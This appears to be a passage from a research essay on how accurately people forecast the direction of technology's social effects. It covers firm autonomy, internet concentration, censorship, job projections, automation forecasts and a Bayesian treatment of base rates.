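The last term is squared because the problems left over are the rare ones. The total is lowest when

z = 1 − a ÷ 2H

If *a*, the cost of learning, is £40 a week and *H*, the cost of asking head office, is £50, the manager learns about 60 per cent of the kinds of problem and settles 84 per cent of the problems that come up. If software halves the cost of learning, the manager settles 96 per cent. If a network instead halves the cost of asking head office, the manager settles only 36 per cent. If both costs halve, the manager still settles 84 per cent.

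Bloom and colleagues tested the idea on 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers matched the answers to records of each firm's technology. Plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with planning software, which gathers stocks, orders and accounts in one database, and 0.19 less in firms with intranets, the private networks that connect a company's sites. In an earlier draft by Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010), the two effects were 0.12 and 0.11, so the directions are more certain than the sizes.

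Design and manufacturing software gave production workers more autonomy, as planning software did for their managers. It raised the chance that workers mostly decided their own pace and tasks by about ten percentage points, a large increase given that only 8 per cent of firms worked that way. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' autonomy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Firms that already trust their plant managers might be more willing to buy planning software. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP is based, because firms nearby adopted such software more often. The estimated effect had the same sign as before but was about ten times as large. This estimate came from only 161 firms and is too large to believe, so it is better evidence for the effect's direction than for its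 size.

According to the main estimates, adopting both planning software and an intranet would barely change the autonomy of a firm's plant managers. This may help explain why studies that treated all computers alike had mixed results. Bloom and colleagues also found no clear effect from the number of computers per employee.

The verdict on Leavitt and Whisler's forecast, and on control inside firms generally, is "mixed". Computers centralised decisions and reduced middle management in some organisations and did the opposite in others.

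### The internet and the size of firms

Economists have known since the 1930s that better communication could make firms larger or smaller. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because it is often cheaper to give instructions to employees than to find and bargain with outside suppliers. Many inventions make both cheaper, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls more.

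In 1998 Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher forecast that the internet would favour small firms. They argued in *The Dawn of the E-Lance Economy* that freelancers could use computer networks to form temporary teams and take over work from large, permanent companies. Some evidence at the time supported this. One study that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed had found that American industries that invested more in information technology between 1975 and 1985 came to employ fewer managers and rely more on markets.

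Firms with at least 500 employees increased their share of American private-sector jobs from about 49 per cent in 1998 to about 54 per cent in 2021. Millions of freelancers find work online, but many do so through companies such as Uber and Upwork, which own the marketplace and set its terms.

Internet traffic became concentrated quickly, even though anyone could put up a website without asking permission and no company owned the rules by which computers exchanged data. Craig Labovitz, who measured traffic for network operators, found that half of it came from thousands of networks in 2007, from 150 in 2009 and from about 30 companies in 2014. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had handled about 89 per cent of general search queries in the United States in 2020.

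The internet's openness made it cheap to publish but gave readers no more time to read. Finding something worth reading, or someone worth buying from, became the bottleneck, and the companies that helped people do this became very large. They also benefited from network effects, which occur when a service becomes more useful to each person as more people use it.

Suppose two online marketplaces each have their own attractions, and users also like to be where other users are. Let *t* stand for the strength of people's own preferences and *b* for the value they put on company. If users are spread evenly between those who most prefer one marketplace and those who most prefer the other, then each time people choose again,

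new lead = (b ÷ t) × old lead

where the lead is a marketplace's share of users above one half. A marketplace with 55 per cent of users has a lead of five points. If *b* is half of *t*, the lead halves every time and the market returns to an even split. If *b* is one and a half times *t*, the lead grows to 7.5 points and then to 11.25, and by the sixth round the marketplace has every user. A small early advantage can therefore either disappear or decide the whole market, although both marketplaces are equally open to newcomers.

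The economist W. Brian Arthur described this process in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1996, two years before Malone and Laubacher's article. He expected that in knowledge-based industries, a product that got ahead would tend to get further ahead. He was right about search, social networks and online shopping.

The large platforms have also spread sales across more products and sellers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated that more than a third of Amazon's book sales in 2008 came from titles too obscure for most bookshops to stock. Independent sellers now sell about 60 per cent of the items bought on Amazon. But these sellers depend on Amazon to reach their customers, and Amazon can raise its fees or rank their products lower in its search results.

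Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. Bessen found in 2020 that industries became more concentrated where firms made more use of software they had developed themselves. Large firms might have grown without the internet, perhaps because governments enforced competition law less strictly, but these findings suggest that information technology contributed. The forecast that the internet would break up large firms therefore counts as wrong, even though the internet has let far more people publish and sell.

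### The telescreen and the microchip

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is the best-known warning that communications technology could strengthen the state. Party members in the novel live with a telescreen, a television that also watches them. A dissident in the novel writes that "private life came to an end" once a single instrument could both receive and transmit. Orwell said in 1949 that he didn't believe such a society would necessarily arrive, only that something like it could. The novel therefore can't be judged as a directional forecast.

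The telescreens in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would have needed many people to watch them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, or one for every 180 people, and still couldn't listen to everybody. In the novel, the police get round this because people never know when they are being watched. Computers have since made surveillance easier, because a government can store people's messages and search them once somebody comes under suspicion, and AI can do some of the watching.

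Western politicians mostly forecast that technology would weaken dictatorships. In London in June 1989, former president Ronald Reagan said "the David of the microchip" would bring down "the Goliath of totalitarianism". Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months, but few people there had computers. Foreign television may not have helped either. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller's *Opium for the Masses* (2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those who couldn't, and reported that it had made viewers more satisfied with the regime, apparently because it entertained them. Reagan gave no date, and the governments he had in mind fell mainly for other reasons, so the verdict on his forecast is "undecidable".

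John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In his *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), he told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. He named seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, that were trying to control what crossed their digital borders. Their barriers might work "for a small time", he wrote, but would fail once digital media were everywhere. President Bill Clinton made the same forecast about China in March 2000, when he said that its government's attempt to crack down on the internet was like trying to nail jelly to the wall.

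More than 1.1 billion people in China now use the internet, and the government still blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign newspapers. Barlow's and Clinton's forecasts about Chinese censorship were wrong rather than premature, since digital media have been widespread in China for years. *A Wall Behind a Wall* (Wu et al., 2025) reported that Henan province had also built its own filter, which had blocked more than five times as many internet domains as the study found the national filter blocking.

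Clinton was right that China could not completely censor the internet. Many people there know how to get round the censorship, but this has mattered much less than he expected. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software that bypassed the censors. Nearly half of the students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also spent a few months encouraging some students to read foreign news, partly through quizzes with prizes. These students kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and they became better informed and more critical of the government. Censorship can therefore work even when people can get round it, as long as most of them have little interest in what it blocks.

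Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that China's censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets. The posts that remain can be useful to the government. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found millions of posts about protests and corruption on the Chinese network Sina Weibo. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), they showed that such posts could help the authorities predict protests and identify corrupt officials.

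### The hopes of 2011

Hopes for the internet rose again in early 2011, when protesters who had used social media to organise brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran one of the Facebook pages behind the Egyptian protests, said that the internet was all you needed to liberate a society. Egypt's army took power again in 2013, and Ghonim said in 2015 that he had been wrong.

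The writer Evgeny Morozov had disputed this view in *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011, the month Tunisia's president fled. He argued that dictators could use the internet for surveillance, propaganda and censorship, and that most people would use it for entertainment. He also thought journalists had greatly exaggerated Twitter's part in Iran's 2009 protests, since fewer than 20,000 Twitter accounts were registered in the country just before they began. After the protests, the Iranian authorities posted photographs of demonstrators online and asked the public to identify them.

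*Political Effects of the Internet and Social Media* (2020), by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, Maria Petrova and Ruben Enikolopov, reviews evidence that supports parts of both arguments. Social media is harder to control than newspapers or television, because joining costs almost nothing and users write the content. In one of the best studies, Enikolopov, Petrova and Alexey Makarin examined how the Russian network VK affected the protests of 2011. VK spread first to the home towns of students who had been at university with its founder, which let them separate its effect from those of wealth and education. They found that 10 per cent more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

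However, VK did not make Russians more hostile to their government. Support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more VK users. The network seems to have helped people who were already unhappy find one another and organise. The government could respond by taking control of the network. VK's founder left the company in 2014, saying that allies of President Vladimir Putin now controlled it, and in 2022 Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

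The effect on public opinion has been different in countries with less censorship. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of government fell as mobile internet reached a region, but only where the government didn't censor the internet. The fall was larger where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet, presumably because people there had more to learn. Mobile internet also made people more aware of real corruption, such as the cases exposed by the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies.

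Lower approval doesn't always mean a government has less power, since an unpopular ruler with a loyal army can stay in office. Approval matters more where elections count. Luke Miner estimated in 2015 that the internet accounted for nearly half of the swing against Malaysia's ruling coalition in the 2008 election, when the coalition lost the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution. In the European countries that Guriev and colleagues studied, mobile internet reduced the vote for governing parties, but the gains went to populist parties rather than the rest of the opposition.

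Governments have also learned from one another. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, reported in November 2025 that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. But shutdowns can backfire. When Egypt's government cut almost all internet connections for five days in January 2011, protests spread to more parts of Cairo. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that people had gone out to learn what was happening.

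The internet's effect on the power of states has been mixed. It helped people hold governments to account in countries such as Malaysia, where the government largely left it uncensored. In China, the government kept control of what most people saw online and gained a new way to watch them. A forecaster in 2000 would have needed to predict which governments would be willing and able to censor the internet, whereas Clinton assumed that none could.

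## How often do forecasts get the direction right?

Famous failed forecasts can't show how often forecasters go wrong. To estimate that, researchers have to choose forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then count how many were right. Few have done this for forecasts of technology, and most of those who have did not score direction separately. The best evidence on direction comes from official job projections, forecasts of automation and a survey of scientists during the Covid-19 pandemic.

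### Why lists of failures mislead

People remember failed forecasts because they are funny, while a forecast that came true soon looks like something everybody knew. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 directional forecasts and get 800 right. If collectors of quotations pick up one in ten of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, they end up with 20 failures and 8 successes. A reader would conclude that forecasters are wrong 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. In general,

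odds of failure in the list = true odds of failure × (chance of collecting a failure ÷ chance of collecting a success)

In the example this is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Nobody knows the ratio in brackets for a real list, so nobody can calculate the true rate from the list.

Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* has a typical collection of 26 "clangers", most of them about whether a device would work or sell, not what it would do to society. One, a 1949 remark in *Popular Mechanics* that future computers might weigh only a ton and a half, got the direction right, though the weight was much too high. Such quotations are also unreliable. In this collection, IBM tells the inventor of the photocopier in 1959 that the world market is 5,000 machines at most, but Tenner attributes that number to a consulting firm and says it was for the United States alone.

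A single quotation can also shape a whole book's reputation. In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), the sociologist William Ogburn forecast how aircraft would affect 21 areas of American life. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted by Caslon Analytics, picked out with some amusement the forecast that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births. Ogburn reasoned that some families would put off having children to afford an aircraft, as some already did to afford a car. Births rose sharply after 1946, but hardly any families bought aircraft, so the rise doesn't show that he got the sign wrong.

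Dominick Pisano, a Smithsonian curator, was much kinder to Ogburn in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*. He praised several predictions as insightful and commended Ogburn's restraint at a time when the industry expected far too much. Other scholars have found many of the specific forecasts flawed. These are overall impressions, and calculating a base rate would require judging each forecast in all 21 areas.

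The same problem affects the best-known historical cases, such as office paper and the cash machine. People study them because the outcome was surprising or disputed, so the share of correct forecasts among them would not give the success rate of forecasts in general.

### Forecasts of inventions and their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared forecasts that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical knowledge helped forecasters only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the field did not help. Forecasts that things would stay the same did about as well as forecasts of change. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

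We would expect the last result if indirect effects are hard to foresee. But a forecast can fail and still get the direction right, so a score below half doesn't mean that these forecasters usually had the direction wrong. If someone forecast in 1910 that electricity would halve housework by 1940, and housework fell by a tenth, the forecast failed but its direction was right. A directional forecast also has only two likely outcomes, so someone guessing would be right about half the time.

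For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues gathered forecasts about the telephone made between 1876 and the Second World War, compared them with later events and looked for what the good ones had in common. The best came largely from people who had considered both what was technically possible and what customers would pay for. Many of these people, including Alexander Graham Bell, were building the telephone system themselves. The study is useful evidence about how to forecast but a poor source for a base rate, because people who run a company can help their own forecasts come true, and the company's archives are more likely to preserve what they said.

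Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* is easier to check, because it lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurdity). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

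Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks they probably meant that this many would come true. If so, they were right about half as often as they expected. He also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so we can't tell whether 45 per cent was a good score.

Albright found that about 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when equipment was becoming steadily cheaper and more capable. But these forecasts were about what people would build and use, which is the part that the forecasters of the paperless office also got right.

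The largest of these studies, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), covers 16 reports, mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s, that looked at least ten years ahead. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of the 761 usable forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

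Only 152 of the 435 forecasts, or 35 per cent, met this test. The share was 41 per cent for population, 37 per cent for technology and 19 per cent (17 of 91) for the economy. Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report. The test is strict about size as well as timing, so a forecast that solar cells would reach 40 per cent efficiency fails if they reach only 36 per cent, even though their efficiency has risen.

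Fye and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasters predicted dates that were too late as often as dates that were too early. Like Albright, they also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most.

### Projections of American jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the best source for a large number of forecasts whose direction has been checked. It regularly projects employment in hundreds of occupations ten years ahead, by estimating how fast each industry will grow and how its mix of jobs will change, and later evaluates the results. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2006–2016, BLS correctly projected whether employment would grow or decline in 78 per cent of 759 occupations. Its score was also 78 per cent for 2008–2018, and 84 per cent for 2002–2012.

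These scores mean little without a naive rule for comparison. Because the American workforce has usually grown, someone who knew nothing about particular jobs could often be right by predicting that every occupation would grow. In a 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel sorted 669 occupations by how their employment changed between 1999 and 2018. Of these, 387 had grown, so the rule would have scored 58 per cent.

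BLS therefore scored about 20 percentage points higher than the rule, nearly half the distance between the rule's score and a perfect one. The periods differ, but this probably doesn't exaggerate BLS's advantage. Total employment grew by 3.6 per cent in 2006–2016 and 6.7 per cent in 2008–2018, compared with an average of 8.6 per cent a decade in Handel's data. The rule would probably have scored less than 58 per cent with slower growth.

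The most recent score needs more care. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–2024 reports that BLS correctly projected growth or decline for "occupational groups" 86 per cent of the time. The obvious reading is that this refers to the 22 major groups, such as sales or construction, into which BLS sorts all jobs. The evaluation's own figures rule this out. BLS projected that two of the 22 would decline, and four did. If *k* is the number of groups that appear in both lists, then

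wrong directions = (2 − k) + (4 − k) = 6 − 2k

Since *k* can only be 0, 1 or 2, BLS got six, four or two groups wrong, so its score must have been 73, 82 or 91 per cent. It can't have been 86 per cent, because that would require exactly three wrong groups.

The 86 per cent doesn't fit the 17 categories of education, experience and training that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also evaluates either, because 14 right would be 82 per cent and 15 would be 88 per cent. In its evaluation of projections to 2022, BLS used the same term for a 67 per cent score on predicting which groups would grow faster than the economy, which 22 groups can't produce. The 86 per cent most likely covers the 820 or so detailed occupations, for which BLS asked almost the same question in earlier evaluations, but it could also refer to an intermediate level of grouping.

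The difference matters because the direction of change is easier to forecast for broad groups. Eighteen of the 22 major groups grew between 2014 and 2024, so forecasting growth for every group would have been right 82 per cent of the time. BLS did better than that only if both of the declines it projected happened. Even if the 86 per cent refers to detailed occupations, it doesn't necessarily mean that BLS has become more skilful. Total employment grew by 12.9 per cent over the decade, about twice as much as BLS had projected, so forecasts of growth were right more often than before.

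BLS was worse at predicting which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, getting 57 per cent right for 2006–2016 and 52 per cent for 2008–2018. If these scores cover all occupations, they are hardly better than a coin toss. They are more impressive if they cover only the occupations that BLS expected to grow faster, since only about two-fifths of the occupations Handel studied actually did.

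BLS also had only a small advantage in predicting the size of changes. It compares its projections with a naive model in which each occupation keeps the same share of all jobs. For detailed occupations, its total error was 7 or 8 per cent smaller than the model's in each of the three decades. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, concludes that BLS often gets the direction right but has underestimated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, BLS expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23 per cent, but it grew by 553 per cent.

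Large mistakes about direction were rare. In another comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its projections for 338 occupations with what happened. It found only 12 for which it had projected much faster growth than average and employment fell, or had projected a fall and employment grew much faster than average.

This record is good evidence that people with detailed data can predict whether employment will rise or fall, but weaker evidence that they can predict the effect of a technology, because employment in an occupation also depends on population, trade and the state of the economy. A forecaster could correctly predict that an ageing population would increase the number of nurses, but be wrong about how computers would affect demand for nursing.

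### Forecasts of automation

In forecasts of automation, the technology is the stated cause. The best known, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, meaning a probability above 70 per cent. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then learned which job features, such as the need for originality or dexterity, went with those judgements, and estimated the probability for each of 702 occupations.

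Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many would disappear. Read strictly, this is a forecast of what machines will be able to do, so it can't be right or wrong about the direction of employment. But many readers took it as a forecast of mass job losses. Handel also treats it as implying a 47 per cent fall in the number of jobs over 20 years, or about 27 per cent a decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, which held 9 per cent of jobs, shrank by at least 25 per cent a decade.

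In *Behind the Headline Number* (2019), Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland criticised the method behind the estimates, especially the subjective judgements about which occupations computers could take over completely. They also tested whether the estimated risks helped to explain changes in employment between 2013 and 2018, and found that they added nothing to what older measures of how routine a job is already explained.

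Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers had used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI, and looked up how employment in them had changed. Of the 26 with comparable figures for 2008 and 2018, 14 grew and 12 shrank. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49 per cent despite machine translation, and the number of customer service representatives rose by 32 per cent. The number of telemarketers halved, and the number of computer programmers, whom BLS counts separately from software developers, fell by 41 per cent. Total employment in the 26 occupations grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly more than the 6.6 per cent for all jobs.

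Handel's figures also make it possible to compare several ways of forecasting the same 26 directions:

| Forecast for 2008–2018 | Right, out of 26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every threatened occupation shrinks | 12 | 46% |
| Every occupation grows | 14 | 54% |
| BLS projections | 16 | 62% |
| Each occupation moves as it did in 1999–2009 | 19 | 73% |

The naive rule in the last row uses only past figures, and it did better than BLS. With so few occupations, a difference of three could easily be luck. The rule also has a slight advantage because the two periods overlap by a year. But it is harder to beat than the rule that everything grows, and BLS's score of 78 per cent across all occupations may look less impressive beside it. The rule can't predict when a trend will turn, which is what many disputes about new technology are about.

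The first row isn't a final test of the automation forecasts either. Some of them ran to 2030, and most appeared after 2008, so the period covers only part of what they predicted. The number of truck drivers, for example, rose by 9 per cent, but almost none of them faced competition from self-driving trucks. So far, this counts as wrong timing or a technology that had not yet arrived, rather than a sign error. AI systems are also far more capable now than they were in 2018. Not every decline supports the forecasts. The recorded number of surgeons fell by 30 per cent, which probably has more to do with changes in how BLS classifies doctors than with surgical robots.

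For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Forty-eight per cent expected this, and 52 per cent did not.

The majority appears to have been right. American employers had about 139 million people on their payrolls in mid-2014 and more than 158 million in 2025, when unemployment was also lower. AI could still have caused a small net loss of jobs that other growth concealed, but the widespread displacement that many of the 48 per cent described seems unlikely to have happened.

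On that reading, 52 per cent of the experts got the direction right, about what coin tosses would give. But all 1,896 answered the same question, so the score does not show how often experts are right about technology in general. If employment had fallen, the same group would have scored 48 per cent. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of experts.

### Social change during the pandemic

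Forecasts about technology often concern outcomes that are harder to measure than employment, such as trust or polarisation. The closest test of such forecasts concerned the Covid-19 pandemic rather than a technology. In April and early May 2020, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues asked 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, to predict how American society would change during the pandemic (*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, 2023). The scientists estimated how far each outcome would rise or fall, and the researchers scored whether they had the direction right.

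After six months, good national data existed for ten outcomes, and the average scientist had 50.5 per cent of the directions right. The results varied widely:

| Outcome after six months | Scientists with the right direction |
|---|---|
| Depression | 89% |
| Political polarisation | 73% |
| Trust in other people | 61% |
| Charitable giving | 59% |
| Violent crime | 54% |
| Traditional values | 50% |
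| Concern about climate change | 42% |
| Individualism | 35% |
| Loneliness | 17% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% |

The scientists did clearly better than chance on the first four and clearly worse than chance on the last four. For instance, most of them expected life satisfaction to fall, but it rose. They may have got this wrong because they made their forecasts in the first weeks of the pandemic, when life satisfaction had probably already dropped and had room to recover.

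After a year, the average score across the five outcomes with available data was only 35 per cent. The scientists had expected depression to keep rising, and their score for it fell from 89 per cent to 9 per cent. Their measured accuracy therefore depended on when the forecasts were checked.

A sample of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well as the scientists, and scientists who said they were experts on an outcome predicted it no more accurately than the others. Hutcherson and colleagues also considered whether unforeseeable events were to blame for the errors. In the autumn of 2020 they asked another 270 scientists which way the same outcomes had already moved over the previous six months. These scientists were right only 52 per cent of the time and tended to misjudge the same outcomes as the forecasters had, so the forecasters may have gone wrong partly because they didn't know how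 society had just changed.

The study is probably a better guide to how experts talk to journalists than to how they forecast when they have time and data. Most participants seem to have answered quickly and by intuition. In a separate part of the study, Hutcherson and colleagues examined 719 statements about the pandemic that psychologists had made in the news media. Nearly half came with no justification, and more than a quarter were outside the speaker's field. The study also covered only ten outcomes over six months. With 717 participants, the average score for those outcomes is precise, but another ten might have given a very different result.

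*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports on two tournaments in which teams of social scientists received past data on outcomes such as polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, then forecast each month of the following year. The first tournament had 86 teams and the second had 120. On average, the teams' forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public.

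Grossmann and colleagues found that scientists in the tournaments were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simple models and relied on earlier data. But expertise made no difference in the pandemic survey, perhaps because experts gain more from their knowledge when they have data to apply it to. The tournaments scored each forecast by its distance from the actual figure, so the scores don't show how often forecasts got the direction right.

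### What range the scores support

The table lists the main scores. The first three rows are not directly comparable with the others, because a forecast in those rows counts as wrong if the event came too late or the change was too small.

| Forecasts | What had to be right | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| American forecasts, 1890–1940 | The event or effect | Under 50% | None |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Arrival by 2000 | About 45% | None |
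| 435 long-range forecasts | Event and date | 35% | Random guesses did worse |
| US detailed occupations, 2006–2016 and 2008–2018 | Direction | 78% | About 58% if every occupation grows |
| US "occupational groups", 2014–2024 | Direction | 86% | Unknown |
| 26 occupations under threat from automation, 2008–2018 | Direction | 46% | 54% if every occupation grows |
| Pew's experts on AI and jobs by 2025 | Direction | 52%, apparently | 50% by chance |
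| Scientists on the pandemic, six months | Direction | 50.5% | The public did about as well |
| Scientists on the pandemic, one year | Direction | 35% | 50% by chance |

A defensible estimate is that directional forecasts are right about 50 to 80 per cent of the time. The upper end comes from the job projections, excluding the 86 per cent figure because it is unclear what it covers. The lower end comes from the pandemic survey and the automation forecasts. The two scores below 50 per cent are weak evidence that forecasters do worse than chance. One covers only five outcomes. The other covers 26 occupations, and even if these were independent, a true success rate anywhere between about 30 and 65 per cent could have produced that score.

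Forecasts of how a new technology will affect society probably belong in the lower half of the range. BLS projects outcomes that it has measured for decades and that often keep moving in the same direction. Someone forecasting a new technology's effect on cities, political power or public knowledge usually has no comparable record to start from, and has to separate the technology's effect from everything else that is changing. Wise also found that forecasts of effects did worse than forecasts of inventions. But none of these studies scored the direction of a broad, systematic sample of forecasts about technology's effects, so any single figure within the range would be a judgement.

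## How far should that record change confidence in a new forecast?

The chance that a new forecast is right depends on how common the predicted outcome is, as well as on the forecaster's past accuracy. Suppose employment fell in 40 per cent of comparable cases and rose in the rest, and an economist has been right 60 per cent of the time, both when it fell and when it rose. In 100 such cases, the economist would correctly forecast 24 falls and wrongly forecast another 24, so a new forecast of a fall would have a 50 per cent chance of being right.

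Employment falls in 40 of 100 such cases, and the economist correctly forecasts 24 of those falls. It rises in the other 60, and the economist wrongly forecasts a fall in 24 of them. So 24 of the economist's 48 forecasts of a fall are right, and the probability of a fall in the new case is 50 per cent. An economist who was right 80 per cent of the time would correctly forecast 32 falls and wrongly forecast 12, so the probability would be 32 out of 44, or about 73 per cent.

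The general method is Bayes' rule. If a forecaster is right a share *r* of the time in either direction, then

odds of a fall after the forecast = odds before × r ÷ (1 − r)

where the odds are the probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise. Here the odds start at 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. An accuracy of 60 per cent multiplies them by 1.5, which makes them even, and an accuracy of 80 per cent multiplies them by 4.

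| Probability of a fall after a forecast of one | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster right 60% of the time | 27% | 50% | 69% |
| Forecaster right 70% of the time | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| Forecaster right 80% of the time | 50% | 73% | 86% |

The formula works only if the forecaster is equally accurate in both directions. Someone who always forecasts a rise would be right in 60 of the 100 cases, but their forecasts would be worthless because they would be the same whatever was going to happen. The 78 per cent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics scored on American occupations is hard to use because it combines growth and decline.

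A second forecast helps only if it is independent of the first. If a fall has a 40 per cent chance at the outset, a forecast of a fall from an economist who is right 60 per cent of the time raises that to 50 per cent. A matching forecast from a second, equally accurate economist raises it to 60 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but hardly changes it if both relied on the same data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this problem for forecasts of when AI will match people across a wide range of tasks. Models built from technical details may all share the same errors, so the paper recommends checking them against base rates from other technologies.

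### What doubt about direction does to a decision

Suppose a measure will gain £100 million if a forecast has the direction right and lose £100 million if it has the direction wrong. If *p* is the probability that the direction is right, then

expected effect = p × size − (1 − p) × size = (2p − 1) × size

At 65 per cent confidence the measure is worth £30 million on average, or 30 per cent of what it would be worth if the forecast were certain. At 50 per cent it is worth nothing. Someone whose confidence falls from 95 to 65 per cent still thinks the forecast is probably right, but should value the measure at a third as much as before.

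The two errors rarely cost the same, however. If a measure gains *G* when the forecast is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, it is worth taking whenever

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the gain is nine times the loss, a probability of just over 10 per cent is enough.

Suppose a city in 1950 expects cars to replace its trams and can sell the land under the tracks for £10 million. If it later needs trams again, buying the land back will cost £200 million. Ignoring interest, the city should keep the land if there is more than a 5 per cent chance of needing it, so even a council that is 90 per cent sure it won't need trams again should keep it. The case for keeping the land would be stronger if nobody could clear the site again at any price.

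This reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost anyone can describe a catastrophe that their favoured policy would prevent. The policy may also do irreversible harm. A government that closes a profession's training colleges because it expects machines to replace the profession may take decades to rebuild them. The calculation should include the harms of adopting the policy and of not adopting it, with some evidence that each is possible.

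### Which past cases count?

The base rate depends on which past cases go into it, and a forecaster can choose them to suit the conclusion. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it arises both when probability is defined as a frequency and under other accounts, including those that treat it as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster who relies on judgement instead of statistics still has to decide which similarities matter.

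Take an occupation that machines are starting to threaten. Of the 669 American occupations that Handel studied, 42 per cent failed to grow. Of the 26 that writers had named as threatened by robots and AI, 46 per cent shrank. In Bessen's three industries, textiles, steel and cars, employment eventually fell in every one. Three cases can't justify a base rate of 100 per cent, so statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case of each kind:

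estimated probability = (number of falls + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

For three falls in three cases, this gives 80 per cent. If an economist who is right 60 per cent of the time now forecasts a fall, the probability of a fall becomes 52, 56 or 86 per cent, depending on the reference class. The choice of reference class matters more here than whether the economist is right 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

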